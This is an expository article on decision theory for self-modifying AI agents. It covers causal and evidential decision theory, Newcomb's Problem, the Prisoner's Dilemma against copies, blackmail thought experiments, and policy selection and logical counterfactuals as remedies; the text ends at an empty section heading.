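# Decision procedures that let AI systems cooperate without rewriting themselves

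## The problem of cooperation between AI systems that can rewrite themselves

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it has goals and is unsure what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed most of the field with people in mind, and people cannot change how they make decisions at will. But an AI system with access to its own source code can change its rule for choosing actions, or build a successor that uses a different rule. Researchers call both of these self-modification.

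Two programs may both do better by cooperating, yet each may run a decision rule that leads it to refuse. A program that can rewrite itself and predicts this has a reason to replace its rule before the encounter. Since about 2010, a small group of researchers has looked for a rule that already cooperates when cooperation is beneficial, so that the program has no such reason.

### Goals and the rule for choosing

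The standard theory uses a utility function to describe what an agent wants. The function assigns a number U(o) to every outcome o, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. Agents mostly choose acts rather than outcomes, and chance determines which outcome follows. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. For example, an act that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3, and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 3, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers it to an act certain to yield 2.

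Maximising expected utility leaves open how the agent gets the probabilities. The agent has to work out what would happen if it took each act, including acts it will not take. The decision function (or decision theory), the rule that turns beliefs and goals into a choice, has to specify how. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that maximising expected utility does not by itself determine the best act. Two agents with the same utility function can choose differently because they work out the consequences of acts differently. So an agent could in principle replace its decision function and keep its goals.

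### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case for cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it (Douglas Hofstadter, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, 1983). Two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's.

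| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better by one unit in either case, so it dominates cooperation. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

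When the game is repeated, a player can use its current move to reward or punish what the other did earlier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. A one-shot game has no earlier moves to respond to, so any cooperation has to come from the way the players choose.

Suppose the two players are identical copies of one deterministic program, and each has the information that the other is a copy. They run the same computation on the same input, so they produce the same output, and the cells with payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible. The program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The dominance argument compares the two cells in each column of the table, but one cell in each column is impossible against a copy. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives the program a reason to cooperate, because they have different accounts of "what would happen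 if".

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Both sums run over all outcomes o. The term P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given that the agent does a. It reflects both the effects of the act and any earlier events that the act is evidence of. The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. The agent takes a diagram of causes and effects, removes every arrow that leads into its own act, sets the act to a, and traces the effects. Anything the act does not affect keeps the probability it had before.

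The two formulas agree about most everyday choices but disagree in Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a being called the Predictor that sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The player may take B alone or take both. The Predictor has put $1,000,000 in B if it expected the player to take B alone, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The Predictor has already left when the player chooses, and it was right in all of the thousand earlier games.

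If the Predictor is right 99% of the time and utility equals dollars won, an EDT agent takes B alone, because it treats its choice as evidence of what the Predictor expected. Taking B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. With these prizes, the agent would take B alone whenever the Predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

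A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in box B. Let q be its probability that B is full. Taking B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both whatever q is, and against a good Predictor it usually leaves with $1,000.

Playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy is another form of the same choice. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p that the other player cooperates. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects. An EDT agent expects 2 from cooperating with an exact copy and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. It can also cooperate when the copy is inexact. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability m, whichever choice the agent makes, an EDT agent expects 2m from cooperating and 3 − 2m from defecting, so it cooperates whenever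 m is above three quarters. At the 90% match that Soares and Fallenstein consider, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

None of this makes EDT the better theory, because it can also reject a beneficial action. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum protects the throat whether or not someone has the gene. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't, and among people without the gene the figures are 8% and 11%. But chewing is evidence of having the gene, so an EDT agent that doesn't know its own genes refuses to chew, giving up real protection to avoid bad news about itself. The philosopher David Lewis called this managing the news. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that the agent can already feel its inclination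 to chew, so chewing gives it no further evidence about the gene. However, proponents of the tickle defence think it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, which is a problem for anyone who favours EDT because of its answer there.

So CDT seems right about gum and, to many people, wrong about boxes and copies. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

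### Binding oneself in advance

Both camps agree that the player should bind itself to take only box B if it can do so irrevocably before the Predictor examines the player. Even a CDT agent would do this, because binding itself that early causes the Predictor to fill the box. Fixing a later choice in advance so that it can't be revised is called precommitment. A CDT agent has no such reason to bind itself to avoid gum. Yudkowsky takes this contrast as a sign that the two problems differ in structure, disagreeing with philosophers who had treated them as the same problem.

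Precommitment can use up some of the gain from cooperation, and it may fail if the other player doesn't know about it. Yudkowsky discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which one player, Row, moves first and can either trust the other player, Column, or play safe. If Row trusts and Column honours the trust, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. But Column could get 4 by abusing the trust, which would leave Row with 1. Row foresees this and plays safe, and each ends up with 2. Column would therefore do better to give up 0.2 to remove its option of abusing trust, because it would then end up with 2.8. Row has to know that Column has done this, however. If Column only resolves privately to honour trust and Row still plays safe, Column gets 1, its worst possible result.

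In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate hurts an agent whose partner chooses independently, because the partner defects and gets 3. A commitment helps only if the partner's choice depends on it. This dependence is easier to arrange between programs than between people, because a program can bind itself by editing its code, and another program may be able to read the edited code or may be a copy that inherits the edit. An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and expects someone to copy it and make it play against the copy will use CDT to decide to abandon CDT before it is copied.

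### Superrationality

An older argument for cooperation does not require the players to bind themselves. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that, because the dilemma is symmetric, two rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion. He concluded that each should compare only the outcomes in which their choices match, and mutual cooperation is the better of these. Hofstadter took up the idea in his magazine columns, including *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1983), and named it superrationality.

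*Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Hofstadter argues that if reasoning guides him to cooperate, it will guide the other players to cooperate too, because his rational thinking is no different from theirs. He denies that this involves any mystical causation between players, and calls it "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal", at least among rational thinkers.

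It is hard to assume that two people will reach the same decision. Two intelligent people can think about the dilemma for an hour and reach opposite conclusions, as the survey on Newcomb's Problem suggests. The assumption is true for two copies of a program, but it is unclear how far it extends to programs that are similar but not identical.

### The aim, and who set it

Yudkowsky, writing for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), connected these ideas to the prospect of AI systems that edit themselves. He calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. A self-modifying AI can act on that wish by rewriting itself, whereas a human who regrets being the sort of person who takes both boxes can do little about it. The aim is a reflectively consistent decision function that lets an agent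 cooperate when cooperation benefits it, without having to bind itself first. The agent cooperates to maximise its own utility function, not out of altruism, so it should defect against a player who will defect regardless.

No decision function can meet that standard in every situation. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. Any agent that cared enough about the child would rewrite itself to comply, but this would not show that its original decision function was flawed. He therefore counts only problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the algorithm that produced the decision. He thinks Newcomb's Problem qualifies because the Predictor fills box B for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasons. Allan Gibbard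 and William Harper, early defenders of CDT, concluded in 1978 that the Predictor merely rewards people for being irrational. A reader who agrees with them will find much less in CDT that needs repair.

Yudkowsky's own candidate was timeless decision theory, which belongs to the same family as updateless and functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes agents that treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best.

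In December 2014, MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a technical report on decision theory, the second of six describing the institute's research agenda. The agenda's overview, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argues for studying decision theory with the example of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so a decision theory must define what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. It is easy to stipulate that all identical copies would change with it, but it is less clear whether a program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein thought such questions practical because real systems will deal with others who act on imperfect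 but well-informed predictions of them. They also wanted the theory early, and compared the problem to chess, where it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut before understanding the game as a tree of moves to search. They did not expect ordinary AI research to supply the theory, because causal reasoning, which they believed was flawed, might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system.

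Soares and Fallenstein hold that an agent has, by default, an incentive to preserve its own preferences. Their decision theory report uses the term "optimization target" for those preferences together with the agent's way of working out what would happen if it acted otherwise. They argue that a self-modifying agent gets better at hitting this target without correcting the target itself. A flaw in how the agent works out those alternatives could therefore outlast any number of rewrites, and a system with exactly the preferences its designers intended could still act in ways they would reject. The stakes rise if a system reaches superintelligence by modifying itself, because the result then depends on how soundly the original agent reasoned about the changes. The argument does not involve any drift in the utility function, and whether a stable decision function would also protect the utility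 function is a separate question that needs testing.

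## How cause-based and evidence-based agents come to replace their own decision rule

An agent that can edit its decision function must judge each edit with its current one, so it will repair a flaw only if the repair looks worthwhile to an agent that still has the flaw. CDT and EDT agents both approve some repairs to their own rules, but a CDT agent will turn down others and may accept a loss to avoid them.

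### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it had a different decision function. Dynamic inconsistency is an older idea, in which an agent's earlier and later selves want different choices at the same point. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its later self would decide differently. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent if it wants a new rule only because someone is offering a reward for having one.

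Other writers on AI alignment use a weaker test, and call an agent reflectively consistent if it can approve a successor that resembles it. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold, would approve another satisficer, so it passes. A property is reflectively stable only if agents that have it approve no replacement that lacks it. Satisficing is not reflectively stable, because a satisficer might also approve turning itself into a maximiser if that plan clears the threshold. Wanting to make paperclips is normally stable, because an agent that wants paperclips expects fewer of them from a successor that doesn't.

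CDT fails both tests when the agent expects Newcomblike problems, in which someone else's behaviour correlates with the agent's choice but isn't caused by it. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection" and note that the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham would call it "not self-recommending".

The tests can be easy to pass. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option, which keeps its rule because no other decision theory comes before "alphabetical". A CDT agent could also pass by valuing causal reasoning so highly that no payoff would persuade it to reason differently. He sets that agent aside as only trivially consistent and considers agents that care about outcomes alone. In 2010 he knew of no general method for comparing the expected utility of whole decision functions, so he argues against CDT and EDT one problem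 at a time.

### An agent that expects to meet its copy

Soares and Fallenstein set out a sequence of four events:

- At t = 1, the agent may edit itself.
- At t = 2, someone copies it.
- At t = 3, the agent and its copy may each edit themselves.
- At t = 4, the two play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

As in the earlier table, mutual cooperation gives each program 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. At t = 1, a CDT agent predicts that if it leaves itself alone, both programs will defect and it will get 1. If it edits itself to cooperate with its copy, the copying at t = 2 will reproduce the edit, so the edit causes both programs to cooperate and gets the agent 2. The agent therefore makes the edit, and would give up anything less than one unit of utility to do so. The edit must also prevent the programs from reconsidering with CDT at t = 3, because a program that could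 reconsider would change itself back.

Suppose the agent had no chance to edit itself at t = 1. At t = 3 the copy already exists, and the agent takes the copy's choice as fixed, so it expects one more unit from remaining a defector than from becoming a cooperator. The copy reasons the same way, so neither edits itself and each gets 1. The two programs run the same computation, so either both will make the edit or neither will. But a CDT agent ignores this because neither program's edit causes the other's.

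After the copying, CDT would give good advice to an outsider. A programmer who could edit one of the two programs and wanted that program to do well should make it defect, because the other program would stay the same. The CDT agent treats its own decision to edit itself as if it were this kind of outside intervention. The main dispute is whether that is a mistake.

The agent's preferences are the same at t = 1 and t = 3, and it maximises expected utility both times, yet it reaches opposite conclusions. Soares and Fallenstein trace the difference to the other part of its optimization target, its way of working out what would happen if it acted otherwise. At t = 1, the copy's behaviour is among the effects of the agent's choice. By t = 3 it no longer is, so the agent is aiming at something different even though its utility function and the wording of its rule have not changed. They describe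 this as drift in the optimization target, and a CDT agent that foresees the drift will try to prevent it. (Whether the drift also counts as a distortion of the agent's goals is a separate question.)

If a CDT agent could adopt any decision rule at time t, it would choose to act from then on in whatever way a causal calculation made at t would have rated best. The modified agent takes one box from a Predictor that examines it after t, and cooperates with copies made after t. But it still takes both boxes if the Predictor examined it before t, and defects against copies made before t.

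Yudkowsky had earlier described a more complete conversion. He argued that a CDT agent that expected to face Newcomblike problems without warning would resolve to act as an ideal one-boxer in all of them, and so become one. Soares and Fallenstein's analysis implies that the agent would resolve to do this only in problems that begin after it makes the resolution.

### Blackmail based on the original source code

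The remaining gap matters if other people can start a problem in the agent's past. Soares and Fallenstein show how with two blackmail cases.

In the first, counterfactual blackmail, a wealthy AI agent trades on the stock market. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

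Once the virus is released, a CDT agent pays, because it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent certain to refuse would never have faced the demand. If the CDT agent could edit itself before the researcher got its code, it would make itself refuse, because the edit would cause the researcher not to release the virus.

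In Retro Blackmail, the researcher steals the agent's original source code first, and the agent can then edit itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher has to predict from the original code whether the agent will edit itself to refuse blackmail. An agent whose original code would lead it to make that edit is safe.

A CDT agent does not make this edit. The researcher's prediction depends on an instance run from the old code, and nothing the agent does now has any causal effect on that instance. If the instance edits itself to refuse, the researcher will not release the virus whatever the agent does, so the agent's own edit gains nothing. If the instance doesn't, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an agent that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Let q be the agent's probability that the instance leaves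 itself unedited. The edit then has an expected cost of 50q million dollars and no expected benefit. If q is 1, the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the edit, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, because it would rather lose $149 million than $150 million.

A CDT agent never sees a reason to make the edit, because the researcher's instance is causally separate from the agent from the moment the agent starts running. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that systems approximating CDT would not reach a satisfactory decision procedure by modifying themselves. They look for a remedy in choosing whole policies and in treating all instances of a program as sharing one output.

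The perfect predictor and the honest blackmailer are simplifications. The argument holds as long as someone has the old code and can use it to predict the agent's behavior fairly well, which could easily be true of the developers. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who can tell with 90% accuracy whether their system will cooperate with them.

### A causal agent that may be inside the prediction

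A CDT agent might not need rewriting if it has different beliefs about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's Problem may be a simulation the Predictor is running to make its prediction. If so, taking one box causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

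The idea also works for weaker predictors. Suppose the Predictor flips a coin, fills the box at random on heads and simulates the agent on tails, which makes it 75% accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of one quarter or one third to being the simulation. Even at one quarter, a CDT agent expects $249,250 more from taking one box than from taking both.

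Cooper and colleagues proved that whenever the behaviour of others varies smoothly with the agent's probability of taking each action, there is a way to assign beliefs about the agent's location so that CDT permits any policy the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. CDT may also permit worse policies. The proof fails when the behaviour of others jumps, and they show that for some such problems no reasonable assignment of these beliefs always works.

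In Retro Blackmail, this approach would give a CDT agent a causal reason to accept the repair. If the agent thinks it may be the simulation that the researcher is running, and it cares about the real agent's money, then editing itself may prevent the release. But a researcher who acts only above some level of confidence changes behavior abruptly at that level, so the general result may not cover this case. The agent also has to believe that it could be part of someone's prediction, which is harder to accept when the prediction doesn't come from a simulation. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent without these unusual beliefs would take both boxes from that predictor, even if it could commit itself at any time after birth.

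### Evidence-based agents and Newcomb's Soda

An EDT agent cooperates with its copy without any editing, but it has other reasons to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky shows this with a problem called Newcomb's Soda. Participants in a clinical trial each drink one of two sodas, assigned with equal probability, without knowing which. The Chocolate Soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda does the same for vanilla. They then choose one of the two ice creams. Those who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, whatever they eat, and those who eat vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

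After drinking, an EDT agent takes its choice of ice cream as evidence of which soda it drank. Chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $101,000, so the agent eats chocolate. Before the agent drinks, however, committing to a flavour gives it no evidence about which soda it will get, so committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $1,000 to edit itself in advance to eat vanilla.

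The tickle defence doesn't help here, because the agent can't detect the unconscious desire before choosing. Another objection comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who later criticised a similar problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, because its statistics can't describe a population of EDT agents. None of those agents would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. In the same way, if all the earlier participants in the soda problem had used EDT, they would all have eaten chocolate, and the choice would not have been evidence about the soda. The agent loses money only if it applies statistics about people who decide differently to itself.

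Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail case avoids this objection. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if the researcher sent a message explaining the setup and asking for the money. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. Once the message arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that there is one, so an EDT agent pays. The correlation comes from the researcher's prediction of this particular agent, so it doesn't depend on how others behave.

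The payment does not prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases, for an expected loss of $0.6 million. Even an EDT agent can calculate this before any message arrives, and it would then spend up to $99.6 million to make itself refuse.

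A CDT agent therefore has to repair itself while it can still causally affect the event it wants to influence, whereas an EDT agent has to do so before it receives the news that will mislead it. In Retro Blackmail, an EDT agent would accept the repair if it considered it before any virus appeared, because its decision would be strong evidence about what the instance run from its old code will do.

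### Gauthier and McClennen on choosing a disposition

Philosophers had studied similar choices in people. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) examines David Gauthier's argument that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when keeping it has the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser estimates how likely others are to cooperate, and cooperates whenever it expects to do better by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated.

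Let c be the payoff from mutual cooperation, d the payoff from mutual defection, and p the probability that the other person is a constrained maximiser. A straightforward maximiser gets d, since nobody will cooperate with it. A constrained maximiser gets pc + (1 − p)d, which is larger whenever p is above zero. With the payoffs used above, a constrained maximiser gets 1 + p, compared with 1 for a straightforward maximiser. So someone who starts out purely self-interested should become a constrained maximiser, much as the CDT agent should edit itself at t = 1.

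The argument assumes that each person can see the other's disposition. Otherwise it would be better still to look trustworthy and then break the agreement. A program whose partner can read its code comes closer to meeting this condition than a person does. Mintoff raises two further difficulties. First, Gauthier treats p as fixed, although the other person is also choosing a disposition and may take the first person's choice into account. Second, two constrained maximisers may fail to cooperate even when each can see the other's disposition. Each will cooperate if it expects the other to, but neither starts with a reason to expect this.

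One could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for people who would return cooperation if they moved second. Mintoff objects that someone who is trustworthy but doesn't trust others would pass this test and still defect when both players move at once. He still thinks Gauthier's basic idea is sound, and reworks the argument to avoid these problems.

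McClennen's game between Row and Column showed that agents may have to give something up to commit to a plan, and this loss concerned him. In Yudkowsky's account, McClennen contrasts "sophisticated" choosers, who foresee that they will want to abandon a plan and give something up to prevent it, with "resolute" choosers, who just carry the plan out. Ulysses was a sophisticated chooser when he had himself tied to the mast. Resolute choosers do better because they avoid the loss. Yudkowsky thinks it is better still to have a rule that gives the same answer when the agent plans and when it acts, so that no resolve is necessary. An agent with such a rule also does well in problems it had no chance to prepare for.

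A causal theorist can reply that Ulysses is a poor comparison because he expects his preferences to change, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's Problem prefers more money throughout and commits itself only in order to influence the Predictor. Yudkowsky answers that the Predictor is equally accurate about players who commit early and players who decide on the spot. Both kinds of player leave with the same money if they take the same boxes, so any money spent on committing early is wasted. The causal theorist still sees a difference, because only the early player's decision caused the box to be full.

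### Whether wanting a new rule discredits the old one

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had the choice of becoming millionaires, because there was no million in their box when they chose. He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that the Predictor rewards irrationality, though he prefers "pre-rewarded", since the reward comes before the act.

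Lewis also asks whether a predictor could do the same to EDT agents. If it announces that it will leave a million for players it expects to make the choice EDT counts as irrational, that choice becomes strong evidence of a million. EDT then counts it as rational, so the story contradicts itself. An EDT agent therefore can't be sure, when it chooses, that the choice it rejects is the one that comes with the million. Lewis concludes that the two sides have reached "a standoff", because one-boxers can consistently deny that the Predictor rewards irrationality. His argument doesn't protect EDT agents from Evidential Blackmail, where the agent loses money by reacting to news and can foresee the loss only before the news arrives.

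The philosopher James Joyce gives causal theorists a way to admit some regret. His character Rachel takes the $1,000 and agrees that she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses it, like her friend Irene. But she says she wishes she had Irene's options and still doesn't endorse Irene's choice.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues against Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In one case, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber can see that threats no longer work. Taking the drug is rational, but that does not make it rational for the man to burn his own manuscripts while under its influence.

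In another case, someone on a desert island makes himself ignore all threats, because only this will keep a companion with a bomb from enslaving him. In a lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, but later revised his view.

An agent that has edited itself to refuse blackmail runs the same risk. Soares and Fallenstein remove this risk by making their researcher a perfect predictor, but a fallible one would sometimes release the virus against an agent that will not pay. If agents that pay always face the demand, refusing is still the better policy as long as the researcher makes this error less than two thirds of the time. When the error happens, though, the agent loses $150 million when it could have paid and lost only $100 million, and Parfit would call that refusal irrational.

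Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument, which used the standard theory of self-interest to show that people should adopt Gauthier's theory instead. If the standard theory is true, then Gauthier's conflicting theory is false. If the standard theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for anything. Likewise, an agent's use of CDT to pick a replacement does not show that the replacement is the correct account of rational choice.

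Yudkowsky accepts that an agent may want a different decision rule even if its current one is not bad. In his example, the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence demands that the agent choose by alphabetical order. Poor results alone do not show that a rule is bad either. People with the throat abscess gene do worse than others and may wish for different genes, but this gives them no reason to wish for a different decision function.

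To separate the cases, he defines a decision-determined problem as one in which the payoff can depend on what the agent chooses, or will choose, in the decisions it actually faces, but on nothing else about the agent. The Alphabetical Box fails this condition, as does a problem with a predictor that dislikes everyone who uses a certain theory. The usual version of Newcomb's Problem meets it, but Nozick's original version does not, because its predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin.

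CDT is the best rule for a narrower class that Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems, in which the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. A causal theorist can say that only these problems are fair, and that the tendency to take one box is a fixed trait like a gene. Yudkowsky's best reply is a case that philosophers call Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert, and rescuing him would cost the driver $20. The man can promise to pay $100 after the rescue, but the driver can judge whether he will keep his word. If the man will see no reason to pay once he is safe, the driver leaves him behind. The driver cares only about making a profit, not about the man's theory of rationality. Any agent that deals with others who try to predict it will meet problems like this, though a CDT agent can handle some of them by caring about its reputation.

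This makes Newcomblike problems look less contrived, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the dominance argument for two-boxing relies on CDT's own way of imagining alternatives, and they prefer to compare how much utility each theory achieves in practice. Lewis would answer that this compares people who had different options. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes judging a theory by what would happen if it were imposed on a whole population. By this measure, and under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. But anyone who thinks a theory should be judged one act at a time could reject this measure.

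The prediction about behaviour doesn't depend on settling this. Even a causal theorist can agree that a CDT agent that cares only about outcomes should abandon CDT before someone copies it. Retro Blackmail is more open to dispute, because a causal theorist can say the agent is right to turn down the repair.

The agent's designers cannot use that defence. They write the original code before anyone can steal it, so their choice causally affects every instance that a blackmailer might later run. Even designers who use CDT themselves have reason to build an agent that doesn't use it if they expect others to predict the agent from its code.

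## Decision theories designed to need no rewriting

Designers who reject CDT need a decision function that avoids two of its problems. A CDT agent reconsiders after every observation, so it abandons plans it would earlier have committed itself to if it could. It also treats its choice as independent of every other run of the same program, so it defects against its own copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a remedy for each problem. With policy selection, the agent chooses in advance what to do after each possible observation, then follows that plan. With logical counterfactuals, it considers what would happen if its computation gave a different output everywhere it runs. Timeless decision theory uses only logical counterfactuals, while updateless and functional decision theory use both.

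### Choosing a plan before observing anything

A policy π assigns an action π(o) to every observation o the agent might make. An agent that uses policy selection calculates the expected utility of each policy from the probabilities it had before it observed anything. It picks the best policy, π*, and takes the action π*(o) when it observes o. In most problems it acts like an agent that updates its probabilities on o and then chooses the best action. Where they differ, policy selection does better on average, because updating first and then choosing is itself one of the policies the agent could have picked.

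In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's Problem, both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000, and the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the agent to take only box B when it sees both boxes full. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that plans to take only B when it is full, and both boxes when B is empty, expects $990,010. An agent that plans to take both boxes whatever it sees expects $11,000. CDT and EDT agents follow the second plan, because once they see the million they have no reason to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay to be blindfolded here, since the Predictor usually leaves box B empty for an agent that would take both boxes after seeing them full. An agent that selects policies follows the first plan and has no reason to avoid information.

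An agent that sets observations aside in this way can still learn. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and then 4/9 if the first ball was red. The agent chooses this policy before seeing any draws, and its answers are the same as those given by Bayesian updating.

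Policy selection alone does not solve every problem. A CDT agent that selected policies would refuse ordinary blackmail, but it would still pay a blackmailer who had predicted its behavior from its original code, because its choice of policy has no causal effect on that prediction.

### Supposing that a computation had a different output

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone could know the exact physical state of both machines without having done the multiplication. On an ordinary causal diagram, this person should learn nothing about the Venus display from looking at the Mars display, since they already know everything that affects either one. But if the Mars display reads 56,088, they can be confident that the Venus display does too. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to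 the diagram for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. The node represents logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a known calculation.

An agent's decision is also the result of a calculation, so it gets a node too. Arrows lead from it to the agent's act, the act of any copy, and the prediction of anyone who models the agent. To weigh an option, the agent sets this node to that option and traces what changes. A CDT agent instead sets the node for its physical act, which has no arrow to the copy's act or the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with reaching this idea independently.

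Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the relation these arrows represent, and distinguish it from coincidence. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both be pink, but if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The distinction lets an agent take one box from the Predictor and still chew gum, because the Predictor's forecast depends on how the agent reasons and the gene for throat abscesses does not.

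They also argue that leaving out these arrows makes a CDT agent's choices unstable. In the story Death in Damascus, Death tells a man there that it is coming for him tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book based on a perfect prediction of where the man will be. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay assumes that Death will be in Damascus whatever it does, so it prefers to flee. Once it expects to flee, it prefers to stay. James Joyce devised a procedure that lets the agent settle on a 50.05% probability of staying, but the agent then acts as if it had about an even chance of escaping. So it would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, even though using the coin to choose would give it a real 50% chance of survival. An agent that uses logical counterfactuals supposes that the book would have changed along with its decision.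 It would buy the coin if one were available, and otherwise stay in Damascus and save the $1,000.

### Timeless decision theory and counterfactual mugging

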